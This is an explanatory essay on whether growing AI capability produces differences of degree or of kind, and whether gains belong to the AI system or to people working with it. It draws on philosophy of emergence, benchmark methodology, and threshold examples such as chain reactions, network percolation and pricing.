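# When More Capability Produces New Kinds of Effect, and Whether the Gain Belongs to the AI or to People Working with It

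## What are the two questions?

News of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often takes the form "AI can now do X". This leaves open two questions, which have to be answered separately. The first is whether the AI is doing something of a new kind or doing the same things faster, more cheaply or with fewer failures. The second is whether the gain belongs to the AI itself or to the AI together with the people, tools and habits around it.

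An invented example raises both questions. A translation program takes three minutes per sentence and gets about one sentence in twenty wrong. Firms use it for letters. Then its makers speed it up to a sentence a second, 180 times as fast, and change nothing else, so its error rate stays the same. A traveller with a sick child can now walk into a pharmacy abroad, with no interpreter in town, and talk to a pharmacist who doesn't speak her language. If they need forty sentences between them, they wait forty seconds in total for the translations, instead of the two hours the old program would have taken. On average two of the forty sentences will be wrong, and the two people correct those themselves by rephrasing a question when the answer makes no sense, and by writing the dose down as a number and both pointing at it.

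The first question is what is new. Live conversation between these two strangers was out of reach before and is now easy, though the program translates no better than it did. The second question is whether the gain belongs to the program or to the people working with it. Only the program changed, which is a fair reason to credit it. But getting the dose right also takes two attentive people and the trick with the written number. Without their corrections, the exchange would still be fast but would contain two mistakes, one of which may be the dose.

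### Capability, effect, degree and kind

A capability is what a system can do at a stated level of success, cost and speed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "reliably". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent (an AI program that acts in steps and uses tools) that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. If one failure does not make the next more likely, the chance that it succeeds three times running is 0.75³, about 42%, and the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, a little over 98%. An airline that needs every booking right and a programmer who can throw away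 bad drafts will therefore describe the same agent very differently, and both will be right.

An effect is what happens in the world as a result of using a capability. The talk in the pharmacy is an effect. An existing capability can produce a new effect, and a new capability has no effect until someone uses it.

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished differences in degree from differences in kind in *Intellect* (Adler, 2020, a reprint of a much older chapter). Two things differ in degree if both have a property and one has more of it, as when one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind if one has even a single property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Things that differ in kind may also differ in degree in any number of other ways.

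That test is weaker than it sounds. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper on Adler's earlier book about humans and animals, observed that by this standard a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. The translation program raises a similar worry. The new version can translate a sentence within a second and the old one can't, so by this test they seem to differ in kind, even though the cutoff could have been set at any speed. Much of the dispute over degree and kind is about whether some cutoffs are more than a convenience, perhaps because something in the world changes when a system crosses them.

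### What a language model is

Much of the argument concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Repeating these steps produces a letter, a translation or computer code.

The computation runs through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strengths, called weights. Training sets these weights, without anyone writing rules for tasks such as translating French. The training procedure feeds the network text, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights so that the right word would have scored a little higher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts,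 the first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then adjust the network by showing it examples from the field they want it to work in and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a machine can check, as in mathematics and programming.

Scale means the number of weights in a model, the amount of text it is trained on, and the amount of computation used. A large model differs from a small one in degree on each of these measures. Researchers have argued at length about whether its abilities also differ only in degree, or whether there are "emergent abilities", meaning abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. "More" has also come to include things other than size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, larger training runs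 produced most of the past decade's advances, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

### Model, harness, system, whole

Everyday speech uses "the AI" for several different objects. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and went through more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents to find out how people distinguish these objects, and found the distinctions blurred. For present-day AI, they propose that a model is the trained weights together with the architecture (the layout of the network), and that a system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside and the configuration that connects the parts. On this account a model is never a system by itself, because it takes nothing in from the world and changes nothing there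 without the other parts. In the example given by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

The software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model tools and memory, runs its commands, retries after failures and checks results. Some people call it a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that the field's vocabulary has grown faster than shared understanding of it. In this report, "AI system" means a model and its harness, but not the people who use it.

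Not every definition of an AI system leaves people out. Sun and colleagues trace much of the official vocabulary to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the OECD's 2019 account, an AI system consists of sensors, a logic and actuators (the parts that act on the world), and the sensors and actuators can be human. On a strict reading, a program that scores loan applicants is not an AI system by itself, because it cannot grant a loan. It becomes part of one when the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan counts as the actuator. When an AI system includes a person in this way, it is hard even to state a question about what the AI does without people.

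So the larger unit needs its own term, the human-AI whole. It consists of the people, the AI system, their other tools and their working methods, which together produce a result. In the pharmacy, these are two people, a phone, the translation program, a pencil and the habit of writing numbers down.

### What a benchmark measures

Most claims about what AI can do rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the result is usually the share of tasks passed. A good rule for agents is based on the state of the world after they finish. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, and the grader should ignore that statement and check the database for the reservation.

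Strictly, a score records how often one system passed one grader on a particular set of tasks in a particular wording. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is only evidence, from which testers infer a capability using assumptions they mostly leave unstated. A plain average, for example, treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, the method behind many adaptive school and university tests, instead estimates a hidden ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It can give two models with the same average different abilities, depending on which questions each got wrong. A typical benchmark also asks each question in only one phrasing, and language models are sensitive to phrasing in ways that do not cancel out like random errors.

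A benchmark score also reflects a whole system, even when the headline names only a model. The system includes a harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of the model and the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical jobs done by agents. Picking the best harness brought gains comparable to picking the best model, and some harnesses suited some models better than others. This evidence comes from one benchmark, but it shows that "the model scored X" can be misleading.

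### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a newspaper reports that "AI can now interpret between languages". If this refers to the translation program, it could mean any of four things.

| | In the AI system | In the human-AI whole |
|---|---|---|
| **A change in degree** | The program takes one second over a sentence instead of three minutes. | Two firms that already wrote to each other through the program write more often. |
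| **A change in kind** | The program starts to mark the sentences it has probably got wrong, which no earlier version did at all. | Two strangers hold a live conversation, which the slower program did not allow. |

Each claim in the table needs its own evidence. Timing a task, for example, supports only the claim about speed. In practice, people often offer evidence for one claim as though it supported another.

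It is easy to move from the right-hand column to the left without noticing. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points to the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's recurring study of how people use its models. Among other things, the index reports the longest time horizon of successful tasks in real sessions, where a task's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do it. But the users in those sessions chose tasks that suited the AI, corrected its output, did some of the work themselves and steered it over many turns. The figure therefore describes a person and an AI working together, and quoting it as the length of task the AI can manage alone moves it to the left-hand column.

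The opposite mistake is to infer from a benchmark score how useful a system will be in a workplace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. Outdated tests and leaked questions explain some of this gap. But even a flawless test of the system alone wouldn't measure what a person gets out of using it, because people misread outputs, trust them too much or too little, and also correct errors in them.

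Telling the rows apart is a different problem, because the choice of measure can mislead. If a benchmark gives no credit for partial success, steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability. A measure can also hide a real change, as when a chart of the translation program's speed over several years might climb smoothly through the point at which conversation became practical.

### Why the answers matter

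If faster translation is more of the same, the history of phrasebooks and telephone interpreters is a sensible guide to who will benefit, what will go wrong, and how long people will take to adjust. If it has some property that no earlier tool had, relying on that history may mislead people. It also matters whether the gain belongs to the AI or to people working with it, because past experience with tools is experience of people using them, and is less useful for understanding a system that produces results with nobody there to correct it.

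What needs testing also depends on the answers. A capability that lies in the AI system can be tested without people, which is fast and cheap, but a gain that comes from people and AI working together has to be tested with people. Kulveit and colleagues advocate moving the field towards testing teams, but they do not ask anyone to give up testing AI alone, which they say answers a different question. They grant that a self-driving car has to pass on its own, although it will share the road with human drivers. Tests for misuse, such as whether an AI would help somebody design a biological weapon, are in effect tests of a person with an AI, and they think testing the AI alone would greatly understate the danger. Since trials with real participants are slow and expensive, they would keep those mainly for systems close to release and screen earlier versions with solo benchmarks and simulated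 users.

Some researchers already build tests on this pattern. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a coding benchmark that tests human-AI pairs on tasks that neither a person nor an AI should be able to do best alone. Because the tasks are chosen to need both partners, the results can show how well pairs handle such tasks, but not how common the tasks are in ordinary work. A team test also needs a baseline, which can be the same person without the AI or the better of the two working alone. A gain over the first is called augmentation, and a gain over the second is called synergy. A team can easily show augmentation without synergy.

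A new effect calls for another kind of test, because a translation program's speed and error rate don't show whether two strangers can understand each other. A tester would need to have a traveller and a pharmacist talk through the slow program and then the fast one, and check each time whether they got the dose right.

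## Can a difference in degree amount to a difference in kind?

By Adler's test, live conversation through the faster translation program and a missing arm are both differences in kind, so we can't use the test to tell whether anything important happened. Other accounts define "kind" more strictly. In one of the oldest, a change in amount can itself become a change in quality.

### Quantity that turns into quality

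That account comes from *Science of Logic*, a work from the 1810s by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. He holds that everything that exists has a "measure", a size or amount that is part of what makes it the thing it is. The amount can vary within a range without changing what the thing is. Beyond that range it becomes something else, which has its own range, and so on. Hegel calls the series of turning points the nodal line.

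People often feel they understand a change once they hear that it was gradual, because they can almost watch it happen. Hegel thinks the gradualness explains nothing, because the quality changes abruptly at a turning point even though the amount changes smoothly. Two amounts on either side of that point can be as close together as one likes and still have different qualities.

The standard example of a difference in degree becoming a difference in kind comes from *Anti-Dühring* (1877), by Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels. At normal pressure, water freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C, so at these two points a change in temperature alone changes the water's state. In *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels treats such changes as instances of a general law and takes most of his cases from chemistry. Methane, with one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms, is a gas. Adding one carbon and two hydrogens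 at a time produces a different substance at each step, and the one with sixteen carbons is solid at a cool room temperature.

In *Capital*, Marx argues that a sum of money must reach a minimum size before it can become capital. In his example, a labourer works twelve hours a day, eight to produce the value of his own wages and four for his employer. An employer with two labourers collects eight hours' worth, enough to live as well as one of them. To live twice as well, he needs sixteen hours' worth. If he also wants to turn half of what he collects into new capital, he needs thirty-two, which takes eight labourers. Marx counts him as a capitalist only at that point. Dühring mocked the idea that a sum of money could turn into capital just by growing. Engels complains that Dühring has the reasoning backwards, because Marx works out the minimum from hours and wages and only then remarks that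 it agrees with Hegel's law.

This is a fair defence of Marx, but if hours and wages explain the minimum, the law adds nothing to the explanation. It also adds nothing to the explanation of why water boils at the temperature where its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it. We also can't use the law to work out where a turning point lies, or whether there is one between two given amounts. Engels claims that the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev made an "unconscious" application of the law when he described the element gallium before anyone had found it. But Mendeleev worked from a particular pattern, the way chemical properties recur as atomic weight rises. He could not have found the gaps in that pattern by knowing only that quantity turns into quality.

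Some of the cases also involve more than quantity. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a long review by a physicist, points out that graphite and diamond consist of the same carbon atoms, yet graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent. Engels knew of such cases and attributed them to different amounts of motion, or energy, in the molecules. The energies do differ, but diamond is hard because of how its atoms connect. Engels's last example in *Anti-Dühring*, taken from Napoleon, also shows that more than quantity is involved, perhaps unintentionally. According to Napoleon, two Mameluke horsemen were more than a match for three Frenchmen, a hundred were equal to a hundred, and three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes. The individual riders don't improve as the numbers grow, but discipline, which the French had and the Mamelukes lacked, matters more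 in a large battle than in a fight of two against three.

Engels expected critics who had called the law mystical to start calling it trivial. He answered that stating it in general form was still a historic act. That may be so, but a reader who wants to know whether faster translation is something new can take from the law only the advice to look for a turning point. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, objects instead that Hegel had no right to the idea of measure with which his argument begins. That objection damages Hegel's system but doesn't affect the example of boiling water.

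### Differences that rest on a threshold

Adler's 1967 book, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, distinguishes superficial from radical differences in kind, a distinction Engels lacked. As Economos sets it out, a difference in kind is superficial if an underlying difference in degree explains it, with one thing above a critical threshold and the other below. It is radical if no such threshold adequately explains it, even if some underlying amount is a necessary condition for it. Adler's example of a superficial difference is again ice, water and vapour, which differ in kind because their molecules are more or less active. "Superficial" is a technical term here and doesn't mean unimportant, since steam can drive a locomotive and ice can't.

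This resolves much of the disagreement over degree and kind. Someone who insists that steam is "only" hotter water is describing what lies underneath, and someone who insists that it is a different kind of thing is describing what it can do. Both are right, and all they can still dispute is the word "only". Similarly, the two strangers can talk because of how quickly the program translates each sentence, so if live conversation is a difference in kind, it is a superficial one.

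Adler also allows for merely apparent differences in kind, which are large differences in degree with no intermediate case available. Someone who had used only the three-minute program and the one-second program might think they were different inventions, but would reconsider after using one that took twenty seconds.

Radical differences are harder to define. Economos noticed that without some restriction, every object differs radically from every other just by being itself or by occupying its own place and time, so she tried limiting the kind of property that counts. A quantity of gas has a temperature and a single molecule doesn't, but this is a doubtful example of a radical difference because temperature isn't defined for a single molecule. She suspected that differences in kind might therefore depend on the model of the world in use, but didn't pursue the idea.

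### Heaps

Adler's superficial difference needs a critical threshold, but many things people care about have no exact threshold. The Greeks turned this problem into a puzzle that philosophers call the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, then we can keep removing grains until only one is left and still have to call it a heap.

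The same reasoning applies to the translation program. At one second a sentence, the traveller and the pharmacist can converse. Slowing the program by a hundredth of a second never makes conversation impossible. After 17,900 such steps the program takes three minutes a sentence, so the reasoning implies that they can still converse, which is false, at least when a sick child is waiting. People who object to differences in kind use the same argument to reach another conclusion, that because no single step matters, there was never any real difference between talking and not talking.

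Hegel discusses both the heap and its companion puzzle, in which a man loses his hair one strand at a time, and his diagnosis is sensible. Small losses add up, as small payments out of a fortune do until the purse is empty, even though nobody would notice the difference a single step makes. Suppose a thousand pairs of strangers tried the program at each speed. As the program slowed, the number of pairs who finished their business would fall from nearly all to nearly none, with each step preventing a few more from finishing. The two ends of the curve differ greatly, but where between them to stop using the word "possible" is a decision about how to use the word.

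Some sharp lines are of our making too. The law lets people sign contracts from their eighteenth birthday, though their judgement doesn't improve overnight. The line between liquid water and vapour at 100 °C is different, because it also shows up in measurements that nobody used to draw it. A thermometer in a kettle climbs steadily to 100 °C and then stops, even with the flame still on, because the heat now goes into turning liquid into vapour. A change in a second, independent measurement at the same place is good evidence that a line isn't just a convention.

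So the abruptness of a change is not a reliable sign of how much difference it makes, since a gradual change can produce a real difference and some abrupt changes are minor. An account of "kind" that doesn't depend on abruptness would be more useful.

### New concepts for larger things

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 *Science* essay "More Is Different" that new properties appear at each new scale, and that understanding them takes new concepts and research as fundamental as any other. He accepted that everything obeys the same elementary laws, but denied that a scientist who knew those laws could start from them and work out how large collections of particles behave.

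Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, turn this into a criterion. They count a system as emergent only if it has a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. They take "different" in Anderson's title to refer to the new variables and the rules that connect them. Their example is a fluid. Tracking a litre of water molecule by molecule would require six numbers, three for position and three for momentum, for each of about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Fluid dynamics uses a few bulk quantities instead, such as mass and pressure. Once these are known, information about single molecules adds almost nothing to the forecast, so physicists say that the higher level "screens off" the lower one.

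Krakauer and colleagues say that emergence does not require an abrupt change, and they give an example of an abrupt change without emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer writes its last loop, and then work perfectly. Its performance jumps, but nobody needs a new theory to describe it. McKenzie likewise lists discontinuity among the features that people associate with emergence but that nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient for it. He defines emergence by novelty, which means that the whole has a property its parts lack, as a piece of gold is shiny although its atoms are not. Taken loosely, this definition is too broad, because it also covers a truckload of sand that weighs ten tonnes when no grain does. The requirement for a shorter description that predicts excludes the sand, because the weight of the load is just the sum of the weights of the grains.

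The criterion also partly answers Economos's worry about temperature. The concept applies only to collections of molecules, and somebody had to invent it, but whether a few bulk quantities can predict the weather depends on how the air behaves, not on the inventor.

Anderson's sort of difference doesn't fit neatly into either of Adler's two categories. It depends entirely on lower-level processes, so it can't be radical in the sense that most interested Adler, who was looking for something immaterial in human beings. But a threshold in some lower-level quantity doesn't always explain it adequately either. Nobody explains turbulence, for example, by naming the number of molecules at which it sets in. There is room between the superficial and the radical for differences that come entirely from more of the same thing but that people can understand only in new terms.

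### What would count in a language model

Researchers on language models often use "emergence" for a sudden jump in a test score as models grow, or for any ability that nobody trained into the model on purpose. Neither use meets the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, because both rely on the model's outward behaviour, which is not enough evidence for a system that learns. In a crystal, many identical parts following simple rules produce a new property without anyone aiming at it. But a language model is trained to fit human writing, so a surprising ability may have come from the text. To show emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and find that it had formed a compact internal model and was using it.

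Krakauer and colleagues discuss one well-known candidate for an emergent capability, OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. That is the right sort of evidence, but other researchers concluded that the representation amounted to a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict legal moves. Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by unpublished work on a different type of network, whose encoding of its task reorganised at the same point in training at which its error peaked before falling again. They are willing to call that an emergent capability. For language models, they judged the evidence in 2025 to be provocative and incomplete. Nobody can yet tell in advance which tasks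 a model will manage just by being larger and which would need a change in its internal structure.

They separate all this from emergent intelligence, which they define as using a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems and easily adapting those ideas to new problems. For example, the rule that a force weakens with the square of the distance began with gravity, and physicists extended it by analogy to electricity, sound and light. A pocket calculator is highly capable and contains clever numerical methods, but it can't adapt them to other problems. A gifted mathematician is often a poor calculator but can do more with fewer resources, whereas they see language models as using more resources to do more.

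Krakauer and colleagues' best evidence for the contrast comes from an experiment with monkeys and humans. Both can learn by trial and error which of two hidden rules governs a set of paired symbols, and in both the learning produces the same arrangement of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Humans can also reach this arrangement in minutes if someone explains the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues write that no one has yet demonstrated this kind of reorganisation by instruction in a language model. An instruction does change what a language model does next, but it is an open question whether it changes the model's internal structure in a comparable way.

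Their definition of intelligence includes efficiency, so a machine that solved every problem by brute force would not meet it. Its proofs would still count as proofs, and they grant that such machines may be extraordinarily useful. Capability is enough for judging effects that already exist. The distinction between capability and intelligence matters more for predicting how a system will handle a problem unlike any it has met, since a compact idea carries over to new cases and a collection of specialized methods may not.

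### Humans and apes

The most familiar dispute over degree and kind concerns our own species. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, great as it is, is certainly "one of degree and not of kind". A century later, trainers reported that several chimpanzees had learned to use signs the way people use words. In *The Confusion of the Animalists*, Adler (2005) disputes the books that drew Darwin's conclusion from these reports.

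Adler's own argument, as Economos summarizes it, starts from language. Animals can learn to react in the same way to many similar things, but only while those things are in front of them. People can think about dogs when none are present, and can mean dogs in general. Adler argues that everything physical is particular while the concept "dog" is universal, so the power to form concepts can't reside in the brain. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, an Aspen lecture of August 1967, Adler (2007) adds that brain research could never decide the matter, because it can show only that the brain is necessary for thought, which everybody already admits. Economos thinks the argument confuses a thought with what the thought is about. A spoken word is a particular sound even when it means something general, and a particular brain state could likewise be a thought of dogs in general.

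Adler named a test that could prove him wrong. In *The difference it makes, part 2*, a recorded lecture, he accepts that the human difference in kind would turn out to be superficial if a machine ever conversed as plausibly as a person. No machine of the 1960s came near this. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, on ordinary physical hardware, so his test now counts strongly against him. It would be a weak defense to say that the models only learned from people who already had concepts, because every child does too.

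The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in a 2008 article, "Darwin's Mistake", that Darwin was wrong, but they didn't appeal to an immaterial mind. In their view, many animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as two things looking alike, but only humans can reason about relations between relations, such as a key being to a lock as a password is to an account, where nothing looks alike. They think this gap runs through almost every area of thought, and that language and culture alone can't account for it. They attribute it to a different organisation of the brain. The weakness of their view is that it depends on no other animal reasoning this way, so a single convincing experiment with a crow or a chimpanzee would be a problem for it.

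A third argument concerns brain size. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and, as far as anyone can tell, made of much the same materials, yet only humans have built telescopes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which reviews reasons for expecting sudden jumps on the way to human-level AI, describes what people infer from this. If size is the main difference, a modest increase in brain size produced an enormous increase in results, and a modest increase in computing power might do the same for a machine.

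AI Impacts finds the argument weak for two reasons. First, evolution did not select chimpanzees for building telescopes, so their failure to build any doesn't show what a brain of that size could do if it had been shaped for that purpose. Second, the human advantage may come from groups rather than individual brains, because language lets people share and keep what they discover.

History favours this second reply. People had brains of about the modern size for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone wrote a sentence down. Over that time, the stock of things they could learn from one another grew, though their brains did not. An invented example shows how sensitive such a stock can be to the share of knowledge passed on. Suppose each generation adds one useful discovery and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If half survives each handover, the stock levels off at 1/(1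 − 0.5), or two discoveries. If 90% survives, it levels off at ten, and if 99% survives, at a hundred. Raising the share from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth, therefore makes the stock ten times as large. A small advantage in teaching or remembering could likewise create a huge gap in knowledge between two species, even if no member of one were much cleverer than a member of the other.

That can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised among people did not take up human culture. Something in the individual brain has to enable a creature to learn from the shared stock of knowledge and add to it. Researchers still dispute how much of the remaining difference comes from the brain and how much from accumulated knowledge, and Penn and his colleagues would attribute more of it to the brain. Either way, the case is a poor precedent for the idea that tripling the size of a brain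 produces a new kind of mind. At least two things changed, the brain and the growing store of knowledge that this kind of brain made possible, and the comparison with apes doesn't separate their effects.

### How to test for a difference in kind

The easiest check on a claim that a faster or larger system does something new in kind is whether the effect is absent, or nearly absent, below some value. This test comes from Adler's critical threshold. It is too easy to pass if one describes the effect narrowly enough. AI Impacts gives the example of a scooter brand whose number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, an infinite proportional increase that mattered to hardly anyone. It argues that an important novelty should also produce a jump in some broader, older measure. Live conversations through the translation program went from none to many, but people with no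 common language have talked through interpreters for centuries, so the number to watch is how many such conversations take place where no interpreter is available.

Another test, used by Anderson and by Krakauer and colleagues, is whether explaining the effect requires new terms. Seconds and error rates fully explain how firms use the program for letters. Explaining a live conversation calls for further concepts, such as taking turns and noticing and correcting misunderstandings. These concepts are justified only if they predict something, such as which of the program's mistakes the two people will catch. Because they describe two people talking, if they do prove necessary, the new effect belongs to the people and the program together, and the program by itself is still only faster.

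A further test is whether more time or more copies would let the weaker system match the stronger one. None of these writers proposes the test in this form, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of possible superintelligences into faster, more numerous and better ones is similar. Pouring together two kettles of water at 50 °C gives more water at 50 °C, and keeping it at that temperature all day won't boil it. A thousand chimpanzees would not produce a telescope in a thousand years. The answer can depend on organisation, as with Napoleon's horsemen, where the weaker riders did win in larger numbers, provided that they kept formation. Software costs little to copy, but this need not make most differences between programs disappear under the test. AI Impacts observes that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already existed in many copies, so copying can magnify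 a jump that has some other cause but can hardly create one.

When the translation program is used for letters, 180 copies of the slow version get through as many sentences an hour as one copy of the fast one, so the improvement is one of degree. In a conversation, extra copies don't help, because the traveller can't decide on her next question until she has understood the last answer, and each answer still takes three minutes to translate. More time would be enough, though. If the pharmacist were willing to stay for two hours and the child could wait that long, the slow program would get them through the same forty sentences. The fast program therefore makes a difference in kind only for people who have a deadline.

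## How can more of the same produce something new?

A gain in speed can produce something new when there is a deadline, and a gain in amount or size can do so too. Enough uranium, packed closely, sustains a nuclear reaction that a small lump can't. Unlike small molecules, DNA has room for millions of chemical letters, so it can hold the instructions for building an animal. Water is wet only when many molecules are together.

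Some changes of this sort are sharp and others are gradual. Uranium changes sharply at its critical mass, where a few per cent more or less determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. The division of labour in a growing town changes gradually. Nearly everyone in a hamlet has to farm, while a city has enough spare food to support potters and eventually lawyers, and nobody could name the population at which it became a different sort of place. As with the heap, a gradual change can be as real as a sharp one, but it is easier to see coming because the first potters arrive long before the lawyers. People usually have to understand the mechanism behind a sharp change to foresee it.

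### Chain reactions

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each of them may split another nucleus, get absorbed without splitting anything, or escape through the surface of the metal. Call k the average number of further splittings that one splitting triggers. A single splitting then leads to k in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on, and as long as k is below 1 the expected total is

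1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

The stock of discoveries handed down between generations follows the same formula, so the total is again 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. When k is above 1, the total grows without limit. A small difference in k near 1 has a large effect over time. After a thousand generations, a reaction at k = 0.99 has shrunk to about 1/23,000 of its starting rate, while one at k = 1.01 has grown to about 21,000 times its starting rate.

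Each nucleus behaves the same way on both sides of the threshold. Adding metal raises k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, because neutrons start throughout the volume but escape only through the surface. A sphere of twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. k rises smoothly with size, but once it passes 1, the chain reaction grows instead of dying out.

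The formula also lets people predict the flip from measurements taken before it happens. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium and counting neutrons as they went. The count grows like 1/(1 − k), so its inverse falls towards zero as k approaches 1. The team plotted the inverse to predict which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

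The formula has two limits. First, k is an average, so a chain can end by chance even when k is above the threshold. If each event triggers 1.5 others on average, with the number varying at random, about 42% of chains that start from a single event still die out. Second, k rarely stays constant. If each patient initially infects two others, the infection slows as people recover and become immune, and once half of the population is immune, each patient infects only one. Anyone who claims that a process feeds on itself, as some people expect of AI research, therefore needs an estimate of k and some idea of how it changes.

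### Networks that join up

Suppose a telephone company runs lines between random pairs of people in a population of a million. When people have half a line each on average, the largest group whose members can all reach one another, directly or through others, contains a few dozen people. When they have 1.5 lines each on average, the largest group contains about 583,000.

A short argument gives that number. Call S the share of people in the giant group and c the average number of lines per person. Somebody is outside the group only if none of their lines leads into it. On average cS of their lines do, and when the lines are random the chance of having none is e^(−cS). So

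S = 1 − e^(−cS).

Below c = 1, the only solution is zero. Above 1 there is also a nonzero solution, which is 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2. This is a chain reaction, because if you start from one person and follow the lines outwards, each person reached leads to c new ones on average. The 58% at c = 1.5 is also the share of chains that survive at k = 1.5.

The giant group appears at a definite threshold, but it starts from nothing and grows steadily after that, so a telephone customer would notice only that calls got through more and more often.

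The result depends on the lines being random. If the same people live in closed villages of eleven, and everyone has a line to all ten neighbours, the average is ten lines per person but the largest connected group is eleven people. Conversely, a single exchange with lines to 40% of the population connects all of those people with an average of 0.8 lines per person across the whole population. The average number of links is therefore a poor guide to whether a real network has a large connected group, unless one also knows where the links go.

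### Price and speed

People take up an activity when its cost falls below its value to them, so a falling cost can produce a large jump in how much they do it. Suppose a shop receives a thousand customer letters a month and would gain 50 cents from a summary of each. It would buy no summaries at $2 or $1 each, but a thousand a month at 40 cents. If some summaries are worth more than others, the number it buys rises more gradually as the price falls.

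Machine translation itself passed a threshold of this kind. Warren Weaver proposed a statistical approach in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. The Canadian parliamentary record that IBM trained on contained 2.87 million sentences. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Cheaper storage doesn't fully explain the advance, because computers had also become about 100,000 times as fast since 1950.

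A cost threshold also depends on what the alternative costs. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested the idea on a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run on the same problem, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Stronger models have come out since, so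 the dollar figures are dated.

Speed matters when there is a deadline, as in the pharmacy, and also when work has to keep pace with another process. An office that receives ten complaints a day and answers nine falls behind by one a day, so after a year 365 people are waiting. If it can answer eleven a day, it keeps up. With random arrivals and handling times, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from arrival to answer of 1/(11 − 10), or one day. At twenty a day, the average is a tenth of a day. Increasing capacity from nine to eleven stops the backlog from growing, while the much larger increase from eleven to twenty only shortens the wait.

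Crossing these thresholds changes nothing when price or speed wasn't the obstacle. A shop won't want even free summaries if a clerk has to spend a dollar's worth of time checking each one. The value or workload that price or speed is compared against can also change. Once every job applicant can send five hundred tailored letters for free, employers stop reading them and the letters lose their value. An office that answers complaints promptly may get more of them.

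### One missing part

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that can imitate any other rule-following machine when given a description of that machine. Such a machine is called universal, and adding a single part can make a limited machine universal.

Suppose a machine has a fixed set of rules and one pile of notes, and can add or remove only the top note. It can check whether a row of a's is followed by equally many b's by putting down a note for each a and removing one for each b. It can't check for equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, because the notes are gone by the time it reaches the c's. With a second pile, it can reach any note without losing the rest by moving notes from one pile to the other. This makes the machine universal, meaning that it can compute anything any computer can. Adding the second pile therefore makes a difference in kind by almost any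 standard. A third pile is convenient but adds nothing to what the machine can compute.

A machine with two piles of notes is universal only if the piles and the time are unlimited. Universality doesn't guarantee speed, and such a machine would take absurdly long to translate a letter. Universality also explains very little about recent progress in AI, because general-purpose computers crossed that threshold in the 1940s, apart from their finite memory.

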